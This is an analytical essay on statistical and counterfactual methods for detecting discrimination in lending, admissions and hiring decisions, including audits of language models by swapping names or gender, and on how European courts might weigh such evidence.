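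Judges and regulators have the authority to decide which attributes count, for example by excluding part-time work or requiring that income be included. They have no special knowledge of whether income should count three times as much as years in a job, and data can help with that question. It is reasonable for the law to settle the list of attributes and for a program to generate proposed weights, which both sides can see and challenge before anyone calculates the complainant's diff. If they still disagree, the analyst can run the comparison with each side's weights. If the diff is large even with the bank's preferred weights, the bank can hardly attribute it to the choice of distance function.

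## Counterfactual situation testing: matching against who the person would have been

Learned weights change which men count as most similar to a rejected woman, but they do not change her record. If she earns $35,000, the program still looks for men who earn about $35,000. This all-else-equal comparison changes the protected characteristic and holds every other attribute fixed, so it may mislead if she would have earned more as a man.

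### The objection to holding everything else equal

In a 1984 television sketch, the black comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and goes out in New York as "Mr. White". A shop gives him a free newspaper, and a bank lends him $50,000 without collateral or identification. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that lawyers and social scientists think about discrimination in much the same way. They imagine two versions of a person that differ only in race, and attribute any difference in treatment to race.

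Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar and sociologist at Yale, thinks no such pair exists. Being black in America had shaped Murphy's education, class, speech and humour since birth, so nobody can switch his race at the bank counter without changing anything else about him. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to asking how many people would have taken the Washington metro if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated in January 2017. We can't change only the inauguration, because a different president would have required a different election.

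The objection rests on the view that race is a social construct. On this view, slavery, segregation and similar practices created the racial categories, and institutions still distribute schooling, housing and jobs according to them. Two people of different races who have the same salary and address therefore probably got there in different ways, so matching them on salary and address ignores much of the effect of race.

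*Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024) gives a simpler example. A university grants tenure based only on publication count, and refuses Clara, who has 12 publications. It also refused Mike, who also has 12, so an all-else-equal comparison finds no discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and research suggests that having children reduces female academics' publication counts more than male academics'. If she would otherwise have written 18 papers, a better comparator might be Vincent, who has 18 and got tenure.

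### Why lawful criteria should stay fixed

The university could reply that it may lawfully judge people by their publications, and that it treated Clara as it treated Mike. If the analyst changes admissible attributes as well as group membership, a difference in outcome may only show that the university prefers people with more papers. The *Carson* judgment supports this reply, because it holds everything except race fixed. Judea Pearl, a leading theorist of causation, cites the judgment in support of a causal account of discrimination (Phenomenal World, 2019).

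The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin give a more careful version of the reply, which Kohler-Hausmann discusses. They ask how the decision-maker would have reacted to perceiving the same application as coming from someone of another race, rather than how a different race would have changed the applicant's life. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, describe this as the predominant view in research on causal inference. The approach suits a lawsuit because it holds a bank responsible for its own decision and not for what happened to the applicant earlier. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that it depends on being willing to excuse the decision-maker from responsibility for those earlier events.

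Kohler-Hausmann rejects this too, because the same qualifications can mean different things to decision-makers depending on the applicant's race. Kohler-Hausmann still accepts that paired tests can provide evidence of discrimination, but because most people believe that applicants with these qualifications should be treated the same whatever their race, not because the test has isolated race as a cause.

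The reply seems to succeed for direct discrimination. A bank that refuses a woman on $35,000 and lends to an otherwise similar man on $35,000 has treated her worse, whatever shaped their salaries. Kohler-Hausmann's account explains why this is wrong but gives no reason to drop the comparison. The reply is weaker for indirect discrimination, where the complaint is about the criterion itself. As with the diploma in *Griggs*, comparing people with the same publications can't reveal whether relying on publications disadvantages mothers.

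Álvarez and Ruggieri also see a use for both comparisons. When an orchestra auditions musicians behind a screen, the panel hears only their playing, which should be unrelated to gender, so nothing needs adjusting. An employer reading CVs may rely on the name of a school or on extracurricular activities, which are plausible signs of ability but may also be linked to race. They think an adjusted comparison might be better in this case.

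### Computing the other record

*Counterfactual Situation Testing*, first published in 2023 by the same two researchers, turned the adjusted comparison into a method. The program works out what the complainant's record would have been if she had belonged to the other group, and finds the unprotected neighbours closest to that record. The protected neighbours are still the women whose records are most similar to her actual one. Diff is calculated as before.

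To compute the other record, the program needs a structural causal model, which is a set of equations stating which attributes influence which. The 2025 version of *Counterfactual Situation Testing* illustrates this with a simulated bank. Gender influences salary, and gender and salary both influence the account balance. With A = 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, the published figures fit these equations:

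salary = U₁ − 15,796 × A

balance = 0.3 × salary − 1,165 × A + U₂

U₁ and U₂ stand for everything else about a person that affects salary and savings. The bank refuses a woman with a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,948. (One passage gives the balance as $7,048, but that doesn't fit.) The program computes her male counterpart in three steps:

1. **Abduction.** It works backwards from her record to the values of U₁ and U₂. Her salary implies that U₁ is 35,000 + 15,796 = 50,796. Her balance implies that U₂ is 7,948 − 10,500 + 1,165 = −1,387, so she has saved a little less than the equations predict.
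2. **Action.** It changes A from 1 to 0 and leaves U₁ and U₂ alone.
3. **Prediction.** It runs the equations forwards again. The salary becomes $50,796, and the balance becomes 0.3 × 50,796 − 1,387, or $13,852.

The balance rises partly because men in this simulation save more and partly because a higher salary raises savings. A change in one attribute therefore affects the others.

The bank approves a loan if the salary plus five times the balance exceeds 225,000. Here are the scores for this woman and for an invented applicant with more money:

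| | Salary | Balance | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in the published example | $35,000 | $7,948 | 74,740 | Refused |
| Her male counterpart | $50,796 | $13,852 | 120,056 | Refused |
| Invented woman | $80,000 | $22,000 | 190,000 | Refused |
| Her male counterpart | $95,796 | $27,904 | 235,316 | Approved |

The woman in the published example would have been refused as a man too. Men similar to her counterpart are also far below the cutoff, so the program would not flag her. It would flag the invented woman, because the bank refuses women like her and approves most men like her counterpart. In these equations, changing a woman's sex to male always adds about 45,300 to her score, so the adjustment mainly matters for women who score between about 179,700 and 225,000.

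### What the simulated loans show

The simulation contains 5,000 applicants, of whom 1,712 are women. The paper's acceptance figures of 13.5% for women and 40% for men are shares of all applicants, and add up to the overall acceptance rate of 53.5%. The bank approved about 39% of the women and 61% of the men.

With a threshold of zero, the two methods flagged these numbers of women:

| | 2011 method | Counterfactual situation testing |
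|---|---|---|
| k = 15 | 55 (3.2%) | 288 (16.8%) |
| k = 250 | 204 (11.9%) | 534 (31.2%) |

All 55 women flagged by the 2011 method at k = 15 are among the 288. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* presents the higher counts as an advantage of the new method, but they are an advantage only if the additional flags are correct, which depends on what the flags are meant to detect.

These flags can't be evidence that the bank treated women worse than men with the same finances. Its rule uses only salary and balance, not gender, so a woman and a man with identical records always get the same decision, and a test for this kind of direct discrimination should flag no one.

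#### Near misses at the cutoff

The 2011 method flagged 55 women because their neighbours were not exact matches. In these cases, the average salary and balance of the neighbouring women give a score of about 224,837, just below the cutoff of 225,000, while the averages for the neighbouring men give 227,919, just above it. The bank had refused 59% of the neighbouring women and 15% of the neighbouring men.

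A fixed cutoff can turn small differences into opposite decisions. A woman who scores 224,900 is refused and a man who scores 225,100 gets a loan, although the gap is equivalent to only $40 in the bank. Exact matches are also scarce because the simulation gives men salaries in multiples of $10,000. If a woman earns $94,000, the nearest men earn $90,000 or $100,000, and the program may pick several on the other side of the cutoff.

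If the mismatches are accidental, they should favour women about as often as men. At k = 15, the 2011 method found 45 women whose female neighbours did better than the neighbouring men, nearly as many as the 55 who seemed to suffer discrimination. A court that saw only the 55 might reach a very different conclusion from one that saw both numbers. Significance tests wouldn't correct the error, since 44 of the 55 gaps were statistically significant.

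This problem probably affects any lender with a strict cutoff. Besides comparing the two sets of neighbours, an analyst can check whether the flagged cases cluster around particular values.

#### The other 233 women

The new method flagged 233 women whom the 2011 method did not. Their female neighbours and the men closest to their actual records both score about 210,000 on average, so the bank refused nearly everyone in both groups. The men closest to the women's computed counterparts score about 240,300, and the bank refused only 5% of them.

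These 233 flags therefore come from comparing women who didn't meet the bank's standard with men who did. They show that women's lower salaries and savings led the bank to refuse them loans under this rule. This is evidence about indirect discrimination, the kind the method's designers say they have in mind. The designers accept that the bank might still persuade a court that it needs to consider income and savings.

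### Fair to the counterpart, but still flagged

The method builds on counterfactual fairness, a criterion that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A model satisfies it if it makes the same decision about a person as it would about that person's computed counterpart. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tax authority that uses income to predict fraud. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the authority's model gives him a 20% probability of fraud. In the causal model, being local adds 0.2 to a person's income, so Bob would have had an income of 0.7 as an immigrant. The prediction is counterfactually fair to Bob if it would still be about 20% for his immigrant counterpart.

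The simulated bank fails this test for 376 women, whom it refused but would have approved if they had been men. The test compares each woman only with her hypothetical male counterpart. Counterfactual situation testing also uses the neighbours of both, so it can give a different answer.

Suppose a woman scores 225,500 and gets her loan. Her male counterpart scores about 270,800 and would have got one too, so the decision is counterfactually fair. The bank refused six of the fifteen women most similar to her, who scored slightly below 225,000, but approved all fifteen men most similar to her counterpart. The difference in refusal rates (Diff) is 6/15 − 0 = 0.4, and the program flags her.

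The loan results contain 44 cases like this. In one version of the experiment, the researchers counted each woman and her counterpart among their own neighbours. At k = 15, this version flagged 420 women, the 376 plus another 44 for whom the bank's decision was counterfactually fair. Among those 44, the average number of refusals on the men's side was 0.00, so the bank would have approved every counterpart. Since its decisions were counterfactually fair, it must have approved the women too.

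*Counterfactual Situation Testing* treats such cases as evidence that a counterfactually fair model can still discriminate. That is hard to accept, because all 44 women got their loans. The experiments test every woman, not only those the bank refused. The same 44 are among the 288 women flagged in the main results, and the bank had refused the other 244.

The criteria can also give different results for a woman who was refused. If she scores 179,000, her counterpart scores about 224,300 and would have been refused too, but some of the men around him are just above the cutoff. Diff is then positive because those men have slightly more money than her counterpart, which is the same matching error as before.

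### Law-school applicants

A second experiment uses real people but invented decisions. The data come from an American survey of 21,790 law-school applicants and include their grades and their scores on the LSAT, the admission test. The researchers admitted everyone for whom

0.6 × grade average + 0.4 × LSAT > 20.8,

based on the typical entry requirements of Yale. This admits only 505 people. Despite the weights, the LSAT matters far more, because scores go up to 48 and grades only to 4. A full grade point is worth the same as one and a half points on the LSAT.

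As with the loans, the published acceptance figures are shares of all applicants. Admitted women make up 0.8% of all applicants and admitted men 1.5%, so the rule admits about 1.8% of women and 2.7% of men. By the same calculation, it admits roughly 1% of non-white applicants and 2.6% of white ones.

The rule does not use race or gender either. The methods flagged these numbers of people:

| Test | 2011 method, k = 15 | New method, k = 15 | 2011 method, k = 250 | New method, k = 250 |
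|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 33 | 256 | 78 | 503 |
| Gender | 77 | 78 | 484 | 493 |
| Race and gender, each tested separately | 5 | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| Non-white women as one group | 14 | 130 | 29 | 199 |

The new method flags almost eight times as many people by race as the 2011 method at k = 15, but only one more by gender. The difference comes from the equations used to compute each applicant's counterpart. Álvarez and Ruggieri estimate that being non-white lowers an applicant's grade average by 0.22 and LSAT score by 4.64, while being a woman raises the grade average by 0.13 and lowers the LSAT score by 0.61. Computing a white counterpart therefore adds almost 2 points to an applicant's admission score, while computing a male counterpart adds less than 0.2. The gender adjustment is so small that the two methods choose similar men for comparison.

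#### Testing for a combination of characteristics

A non-white woman may face discrimination that neither white women nor non-white men experience. Lawyers call this intersectional discrimination. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* distinguishes it from multiple discrimination, in which someone faces discrimination separately as a woman and as a non-white person. The paper reports that EU law recognises only multiple discrimination.

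Separate tests for sex and race can easily miss their combined effect. Suppose a lender refuses 80% of non-white women and 30% of everyone else, though all the applicants have similar finances. Equal numbers of men and women apply, and one in ten of each sex is non-white. The lender then refuses 35% of women and 30% of men, a gap of 5 percentage points. It refuses 55% of non-white applicants and 30% of white ones, a gap of 25 points. Only a comparison of non-white women with everyone else shows the full gap of 50 points.

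To test for intersectional discrimination, the researchers treated non-white women as a single protected group, re-estimated the equations for that group, and computed each woman's counterpart outside it. At k = 15, this test flagged 130 women. Only 8 non-white women had a positive diff in both the separate race and gender tests. The paper calls this the first evidence for legal scholars' concern that the law misses intersectional discrimination.

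The difference between 130 and 8 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the separate tests require a woman to show two gaps and the combined test requires only one. Most of the 130 had a large gap by race. Among those flagged only by the combined test, the average refusal rates in the race test were 93% for the non-white neighbours and 23% for the white ones. In the gender test, they were 96% for the women and 94% for the men. These women did not qualify as victims of multiple discrimination because the gender test showed almost no gap, and many could have relied on the race test alone.

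The combined test is also nearly another race test. About 92% of the people outside the group are white, so a non-white woman's counterpart will usually resemble a white applicant. The combination matters in the invented lender's case, but to find out whether it matters here, the researchers would need to compare non-white women separately with non-white men and with white women, and check whether the gaps are larger than expected from race and gender alone.

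### Agreeing on the equations

The test requires a causal model before it can begin. The 2023 version of *Counterfactual Situation Testing* says that the parties must first agree on a view of the world. An expert on the subject then draws the causal graph, and a modelling expert turns it into equations. The paper does not claim that the agreed model is the only correct one, but considers it useful because it makes everyone's assumptions explicit.

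In a dispute, the bank has a strong reason not to accept the equations. The invented woman has a score of 190,000. If the effects of gender are as large as the equations state, her male counterpart scores about 235,300, and the program flags her. If the bank's expert persuades the court that the effects are half as large, the counterpart scores about 212,700. The bank would have refused men like him too, so the woman no longer has a case, even though nothing about her or the bank's decision has changed.

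The equations also assign the same effect to everybody. In the simulation, the salary loss varies from woman to woman, with an average of $15,000 and a standard deviation of about $4,700. Each woman's own loss is unobservable, so the program uses the average, and a court that wants to know what would have happened to one person gets an estimate for a typical member of her group. In Clara's case, using the average effect of gender on publications would give too little credit to many mothers and too much to women without children.

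Even the average effect is hard to estimate. The law-school equations attribute the whole difference in average LSAT scores between white and non-white applicants, after allowing for gender, to the effect of race. But the data include only people who applied. If weaker white students were less likely to apply than weaker non-white students, part of the difference would come from who chose to apply. Like Zhang and colleagues, the method's designers assume no unrecorded common causes, and they warn that this assumption is particularly hard to check.

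#### How much the graph matters

Valério and colleagues try to measure how much the result depends on the graph. With ten attributes, there are more than four quintillion possible graphs, so they use a program that learns plausible ones from repeated samples of the data. They then compute each person's counterpart under each of these graphs and see how much the predictions vary.

In a simulated dataset with three attributes, the predictions varied widely when the program ran without constraints. Specifying that the protected attribute came before the other two reduced the average variance for one type of classifier from 0.0126 to 0.0006. In another run, specifying that the protected attribute could not directly influence one of the others made the predictions even more stable and lowered the estimated discrimination. A result may therefore be stable only because the analyst has ruled out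 the graphs that would have changed it.

Agreement on the graph still doesn't settle what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose half the women in a dataset earn $30,000 and half earn $40,000, while half the men earn $45,000 and half earn $55,000. These records are equally consistent with two answers for a woman who earns $30,000. She might have earned $45,000 as a man, if everyone would have kept the same rank, or $55,000, if the qualities that hold women back in this job are the ones that help men.

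Braun, Daoud and Peña (2026), in *Symmetries of Counterfactuals*, analyse this problem in general. Researchers usually avoid it by assuming a particular kind of equation, but different assumptions lead to different answers. Braun and colleagues show that the data can rule out some of these answers if the dataset includes attributes that are related to the hidden causes of an outcome but do not affect the outcome directly. They tried this on data from a trial of HIV treatments, asking what a patient's blood-cell counts would have been on a different drug. Their test rejected a deliberately distorted answer but could not distinguish between two standard methods. An analyst could apply the test to a lender's records only if they contained suitable attributes.

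Kohler-Hausmann's objection also still applies after the adjustment. The method no longer assumes that changing race or gender leaves everything else unchanged, but it still represents group membership as a variable that can be switched in an equation. Álvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that Kohler-Hausmann largely opposes using causal models for this purpose, and complain that Kohler-Hausmann offers no alternative. That complaint has some force in court, where someone has to decide the case, but the lack of a better method doesn't make disputed equations reliable.

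### When the assumptions produce the flags

The designers admit that using their method to test for indirect discrimination can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy. If being a woman lowers salaries in the model, and the bank prefers applicants with higher salaries, women near the cutoff will have counterparts who do better. In the loan simulation, one could predict most of the flags from the equations and the bank's rule without looking at any neighbours.

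The assumptions also determine the direction of the result. At k = 15, the 2011 method found 45 women who seemed to benefit from their gender, while the new method found none at any k the researchers tried. They expected this because the simulation can only make a woman's finances worse than her counterpart's. The method can still clear a bank whose rule gives little weight to the affected attributes, but it will flag applicants at any bank that relies heavily on salary and savings, even if the bank treats women and men with the same finances alike.

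To remove the disadvantage, a bank could set the cutoff for women at about 179,700 and keep it at 225,000 for men. It would then refuse a man who scores 200,000 and lend to a woman with the same salary and savings. Unless a rule on positive action allowed this, he would have a strong claim of direct discrimination. The bank would do better to look for a less harmful criterion, such as an applicant's record of paying rent on time, but it can't tell from the flags whether one exists.

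The adjustment is more persuasive for some attributes than for others. A university uses publications as a sign of research ability. If childcare reduced Clara's output but not her ability, 18 papers may be a better guide to that ability than 12. But a bank considers salary partly because the borrower will repay the loan from it, and a woman who earns $35,000 can't make repayments from the $50,796 she might have earned as a man.

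The designers answer the charge of circularity by saying that the method provides only prima facie evidence, which the bank may rebut by justifying its criteria. They also think it is valuable to show that apparently neutral information reflects past disadvantage, even if the complainant loses. Both points are reasonable. But an equality body could show this more simply by reporting the gap between women's and men's salaries, what explains it, and how many more women would get loans without it. The bank could then dispute each of these claims, and nobody would mistake them for a finding about how it treated one particular woman.

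## When the decision-maker is a model that can be queried again

The methods that work from records all compare the complainant with similar people, because a loan officer cannot forget a case and decide it again. An auditor can run a model on the same case any number of times. If a lender's model refuses a woman, an auditor with access to it can resubmit her application with only the sex changed and compare the answers. Unlike a pair of human testers, the two applications are identical in everything else the model receives. The auditor needs no distance function and no k, and the result concerns the complainant's own application rather than her neighbours'.

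Auditors still need neighbours when a person made the decision, or when they can't query the model, for instance because the vendor refuses access or the lender has replaced the version that decided the case. When a recruiter reads a model's scores and then chooses, resubmitting applications to the model tests only the scores.

In *Fairness Testing*, Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017) automated the idea with Themis, a tool that generates random applications, changes a protected characteristic in each, and counts how often the decision changes. They ran it on 20 decision systems and found discrimination even in some that researchers had designed to avoid it.

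An exact pair can contradict a comparison with neighbours. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, tried both on models that predict whether prisoners will reoffend. With one simple classifier, changing black people's recorded race to white altered the prediction for 354 of 14,801 people, always from not reoffending to reoffending, so the model seemed to favour black people slightly. But when Joshi matched each black person with the most similar white person, the black person got the worse prediction in 3,723 pairs and the better one in 3,366, which suggests the opposite.

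The first result is better evidence of how the model used race, because the matches were poor. The two people got different predictions in 48% of the pairs, compared with about 46% if people had been paired at random.

### Size and significance in a test of applicant ranking

In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of software that ranks applicants for recruiters. They used invented résumés and a ranking program built for the purpose, not a system in use, although most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

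A language model wrote the résumés without personal details, then produced nine altered versions of each. The versions combined different signals of sex, origin, age, distance from work, languages and disability, while the qualifications were supposed to stay the same. The program scored each résumé from 0 to 1 by how well it fitted the job, and ranked 100 candidates for each of five jobs. Each altered version therefore gave 500 pairs to compare with the baseline. One version, which presented the candidate as an older woman with a disability, stood out:

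| Measure | Range across the nine versions | Older woman with a disability | Limit for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | 0.0013 to 0.0074 | 0.0074 | At most 0.02 |
| Average change in rank, in places | 4.30 to 5.33 | 5.33 | At most 5 |
| Candidates entering or leaving the top ten | 1.6% to 3.2% | 3.2% | At most 5% |

One of the nine versions had a statistically significant change in score, even after correction for multiple tests, but the change was well within the limit. The other eight had no significant change in score. That version was also the only one over the limit for changes in rank, though not by enough to count as a failure, which required more than seven places.

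An auditor therefore needs separate thresholds for significance and size, especially with a model, because more queries can make even a trivial difference significant. Before the correction, chance would have produced a result like this one about once in 12,500 tests. With 100 pairs instead of 500, and the same average change and spread, chance would have produced it about once in 13 tests, which is too often to count as significant.

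A limit on size avoids false alarms of this kind, but somebody has to choose it. Yashwant and colleagues chose 0.02 and suggest also showing executives results under a looser limit, such as 0.04. Neither limit measures how many places a candidate would lose. Since tiny average changes in score accompanied moves of four or five places, the candidates' scores were probably close together, and someone whose score dropped by 0.02 might miss out on an interview. An average change, like the consistency score, can also hide serious harm to a few people.

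#### What the rank limit measured

The warning about rank does not show that the program put older disabled women at a disadvantage. Their average score was slightly higher than the baseline. The researchers also ranked candidates only against others in the same version, so they never ranked altered candidates against unaltered ones. If the program had taken 0.10 off every older disabled woman's score, their ranking would not have changed, and only the limit on scores would have detected the difference.

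The rank measure instead detects changes in the candidates' order. For this version, eight of the 50 places in the top tens went to different candidates. Yashwant and colleagues apply the four-fifths rule to the 84% who kept their places, but that rule compares selection rates, and here the program selected ten of every hundred candidates regardless of how it changed their scores.

This version changed sex, age and disability together, so we can't tell which change caused the reshuffling, or whether any of them did. All nine versions scored slightly higher than the baseline, which suggests that the added text itself may have affected the scores. The researchers could have tested this by adding irrelevant text to the same résumés, but they report no such comparison.

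### Comparing a changed gender with a harmless rewording

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every situation test of a language model should also measure how much the model's answers change when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. Such rewording often changes the answers. Changing a patient from male to female also changes the words, so the auditor needs this comparison to separate the effect of gender from the effect of editing the text.

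They took 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. In one copy of each question they swapped the gender, and in another they had a language model reword a sentence, changing about as much text as the swap did. In a similar medical example, the rewording replaced "somewhat" with "fairly". They gave all the versions to two models:

| Model | Answers changed by swapping gender | Answers changed by rewording | Probability of so large an excess by chance |
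|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 14.9% | 14.1% | 27% |
| Larger | 7.4% | 6.0% | 4% |

Swapping the gender changed only about seven more of the smaller model's 919 answers than rewording did. Without the rewordings for comparison, an auditor might have reported that the model's diagnosis depended on gender in one case out of seven. The larger model's answers changed a little more with gender than with rewording.

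The amount of rewording affects how many answers change. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, a model changed 6% of its answers when the researchers reworded 5% of the text, and 14% when they reworded 60%. Almost any change of gender would therefore look harmless when compared with a heavy rewording.

Yang and colleagues then repeated part of an earlier study, which had concluded that gender and writing style influenced models' medical advice. They used 100 patient descriptions, three questions about treatment and four kinds of change, two of which involved gender. Only five of 120 comparisons between the effects of these changes and of rewording were significant, and all five involved exaggerated, emotional language. Asking the unchanged question several times and allowing for the variation in the answers would not have been enough. The effect exceeded that variation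 in 14 of 24 combinations of change, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of rewording.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison makes an effect harder to find if the rewordings accidentally change the meaning. With 100 descriptions, they could also have missed small effects.

#### Counting changes without their direction

Two edits can change equally many answers and still have very different consequences. Suppose an auditor takes 1,000 loan applications from men, changes the sex in one copy and rewords another:

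| Edit | Approval became refusal | Refusal became approval | Total changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man changed to woman | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless rewording | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Changing the applicants' gender to female led to a net loss of 80 loans, while the rewording led to no net loss, even though each edit changed 10% of the decisions. Comparing only the total number of changed decisions would miss this difference.

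Yang and colleagues used 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses to measure how strongly a model leaned towards "professor" before and after the person's gender was swapped. Making the person a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a 50% chance to 38%. But the model's probabilities were usually much further from 50%, so the share of answers that changed was only 0.7 percentage points higher after the gender swap than after rewording. Counting only changed answers would have made a consistent bias look negligible.

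The researchers did not test for direction in the same way when they re-examined an audit of decisions about matters such as loans and jobs. None of 14 changes to gender, race or age had a significantly larger effect than rewording. But describing the person as black instead of white raised one model's log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average. Random rewording is unlikely to push the answers so consistently one way, so the researchers should have compared the average direction of the race effect with that of rewording before treating it as ordinary sensitivity to wording.

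### Attributes that the model never sees

If an application has no field for sex and nothing else in it indicates sex, the auditor has nothing to change, so the two copies are identical and the model passes automatically. This result correctly shows that the model did not use the applicant's sex, but it does not rule out indirect discrimination. Galhotra and colleagues give the example of loan software that considers only income and savings. If older applicants have more of both, the software will approve more of them although it never receives their age.

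A model can sometimes infer an applicant's group from other details in the record. Yashwant and colleagues recall an Amazon recruiting tool that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". An auditor who changed the applicant's name but left "women's football captain" on the résumé would have missed this. That phrase is easy to change too, but part-time work and gaps in employment are harder to change. An auditor who changes these as well has to judge what the applicant's record would have been in the other group, as in counterfactual fairness, and loses the advantage of an exact pair.

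### Altered applications that no real person would send

Changing one attribute can produce an odd applicant, such as a man who took maternity leave. A model's decision on such an application may be weak evidence of how it treats real men. Generating applications at random makes this problem worse, because it can combine an age of 19 with 30 years of experience. Galhotra and colleagues allow users to supply realistic applications instead, but warn that a narrower set may miss some discrimination.

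Auditors using résumés usually change the name, and have to decide how many other signals to change with it. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,484 résumés male and female names, titles and pronouns, and added descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five language models estimated salaries, and the male versions got 0.98% to 2.82% more on average, depending on the model and its instructions.

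The researchers then mixed the signals on 300 of the résumés, for example by pairing a woman's name with the descriptions used for men. Where names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. An auditor who changed only the name would have missed much of the difference. But one who changed all the signals together could not have told whether the gap came from the candidates' gender or from their apparent decisiveness, which an employer may lawfully prefer.

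The rest of the prompt can also affect the result. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of black and female candidates. An audit with short, artificial prompts could have found no bias in the same models.

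### One changed answer is not a pattern

A complainant whose application succeeds under another name seems to have very strong evidence. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, show why it may be weak. They gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of job applicants each. The two applicants in a pair differed only in having a typically black or typically white name, and the model had to say whether to invite each one to a telephone interview:

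| Model | Invited only the white-named applicant | Invited only the black-named applicant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 |

The newer model changed its answer in more pairs than the older one (1,775 compared with 1,396) but showed no significant preference for white or black names. A black applicant could cite any of the 871 pairs in which it favoured the white name as apparent proof of discrimination, and a white applicant could cite any of the other 904. The older model clearly favoured white names, but some of the 953 pairs in which it did so were probably arbitrary. If arbitrary reactions to names are equally common in both directions, they could explain up to 443 of the 953, because the older model favoured the black name in 443 pairs.

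Models also differ in which group they favour. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested slightly favoured black names, women's names or both. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models in a Japanese setting and also found slightly higher scores for women, although the difference was not significant for one model. An auditor should therefore look for gaps in both directions.

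To test a single complainant's case, an auditor can combine the name change with harmless rewording. Suppose the auditor rewords a rejected woman's application in 50 ways and submits each version under a woman's name and a man's name, using several names for each sex. If the model refuses 31 of the women's versions and 29 of the men's, the refusal rates differ by 0.04, and her rejection was probably due more to the model's sensitivity to wording than to her sex. If it refuses 45 of the women's and 10 of the men's, the difference is 0.70. The calculation is the same as for diff, but it uses 50 versions of her own application on each side instead of 50 other people.

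## Whether a comparison drawn from records would persuade a court

Luong and colleagues presented their 2011 algorithm as a way of carrying out situation testing, which they called a legally grounded method. That is a fair description of live tests, which courts in several European countries accept. It doesn't follow that those courts would accept a list of neighbours from a bank's files:

| | Live test | Neighbour comparison |
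|---|---|---|
| Comparator | A tester outside the protected group | The most similar past applicants outside the group |
| Difference in treatment | Different answers to the same request | A gap between two refusal rates |
| Profiles | The organisers write them to match | The program takes whoever is in the file |
| Unrecorded differences | Organisers can vary the testers, or assign names at random in written tests | Nothing evens them out |
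| Decision | New, with a record of what everybody said | Old, often with no record of the reasons |

A court needs a comparator and a difference in treatment, and the nearest-neighbour method supplies both. But nobody has made the past applicants' profiles equivalent, as a situation test would, so a bank can point to a debt or a poor interview that isn't in the records.

Records also have some advantages in court. The applicants actually wanted their loans, so the bank can't complain of provocation, and a ruling like *Kratzer* is no obstacle. The records include final decisions, which testers rarely reach.

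A complainant doesn't have to prove that a neighbour comparison is a situation test, because national law decides what counts as evidence and courts already accept both individual comparators and statistics. Under the Belgian law of 2007, for example, a complainant could cite the refused women among the neighbours as signs of repeated bad treatment, and the approved men as comparable people who were treated better.

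### Using the neighbours as comparators

In *Brunnhofer* (2001), a woman earned less than a male colleague in the same grade at an Austrian bank. According to LawEuro's *Shifting the burden of proof*, another extract from the European handbook, the EU Court of Justice held that she had to prove that she was paid less and that her work was of equal value. The bank would then have to disprove discrimination, which it could do by showing that the two jobs involved substantially different duties, or that something unrelated to sex, such as a travel allowance, explained the man's higher pay.

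One good comparator can therefore be enough. In the worked example of the refused loan, the woman could name the nearest man, who was at distance 0.08 and got his loan. The bank would look for differences between them, or name the fourth and fifth men, whom it refused. The case would then depend on comparing a few particular people, which a judge can follow. The exact value of diff might hardly matter, and the program would have been useful mainly for finding the nearest man.

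If no such man exists, the woman can still argue about how the bank would have treated one, which courts infer from many kinds of fact. Ringelheim describes a 2005 Irish case in which a lender refused a loan to a Nigerian citizen who met its criteria. The refusal raised an inference of race discrimination, which the lender did not rebut. He did not need a list of similar borrowers, because the lender's own criteria showed how it should have treated him.

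If a bank has no clear criteria, its treatment of the male neighbours is evidence of how it would have treated the hypothetical man. This bank refused three of the eight, so a man like the complainant would probably have got a loan, but this is far from certain.

It is unclear how certain a court must be. According to the handbook, the protected characteristic must be the only reasonable explanation for the difference in treatment, while the Irish Labour Court asks only whether discrimination is a reasonable inference. The example might pass the Irish test but would almost certainly fail the handbook's. The Irish test seems closer to the wording of the directives.

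### Using the neighbours as statistics

Complainants use statistics mostly to prove indirect discrimination. In *Enderby*, the EU Court told national judges to consider whether the figures cover enough people, whether they reflect pure chance or short-term effects, and whether they appear significant. A comparison based on sixteen neighbours would probably fail this test, since chance alone would produce a gap like the one in the example about 16% of the time.

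In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court said that the best approach was to take everyone subject to a rule and compare the proportions of men and women it affects. A bank could object that the neighbour method discards nearly all its applicants. This is a good objection if the complaint is that a rule puts women at a disadvantage, but a poor one if the complaint is direct discrimination. In that case the legal comparison is with people in a comparable situation, so the search is meant to leave out everybody else.

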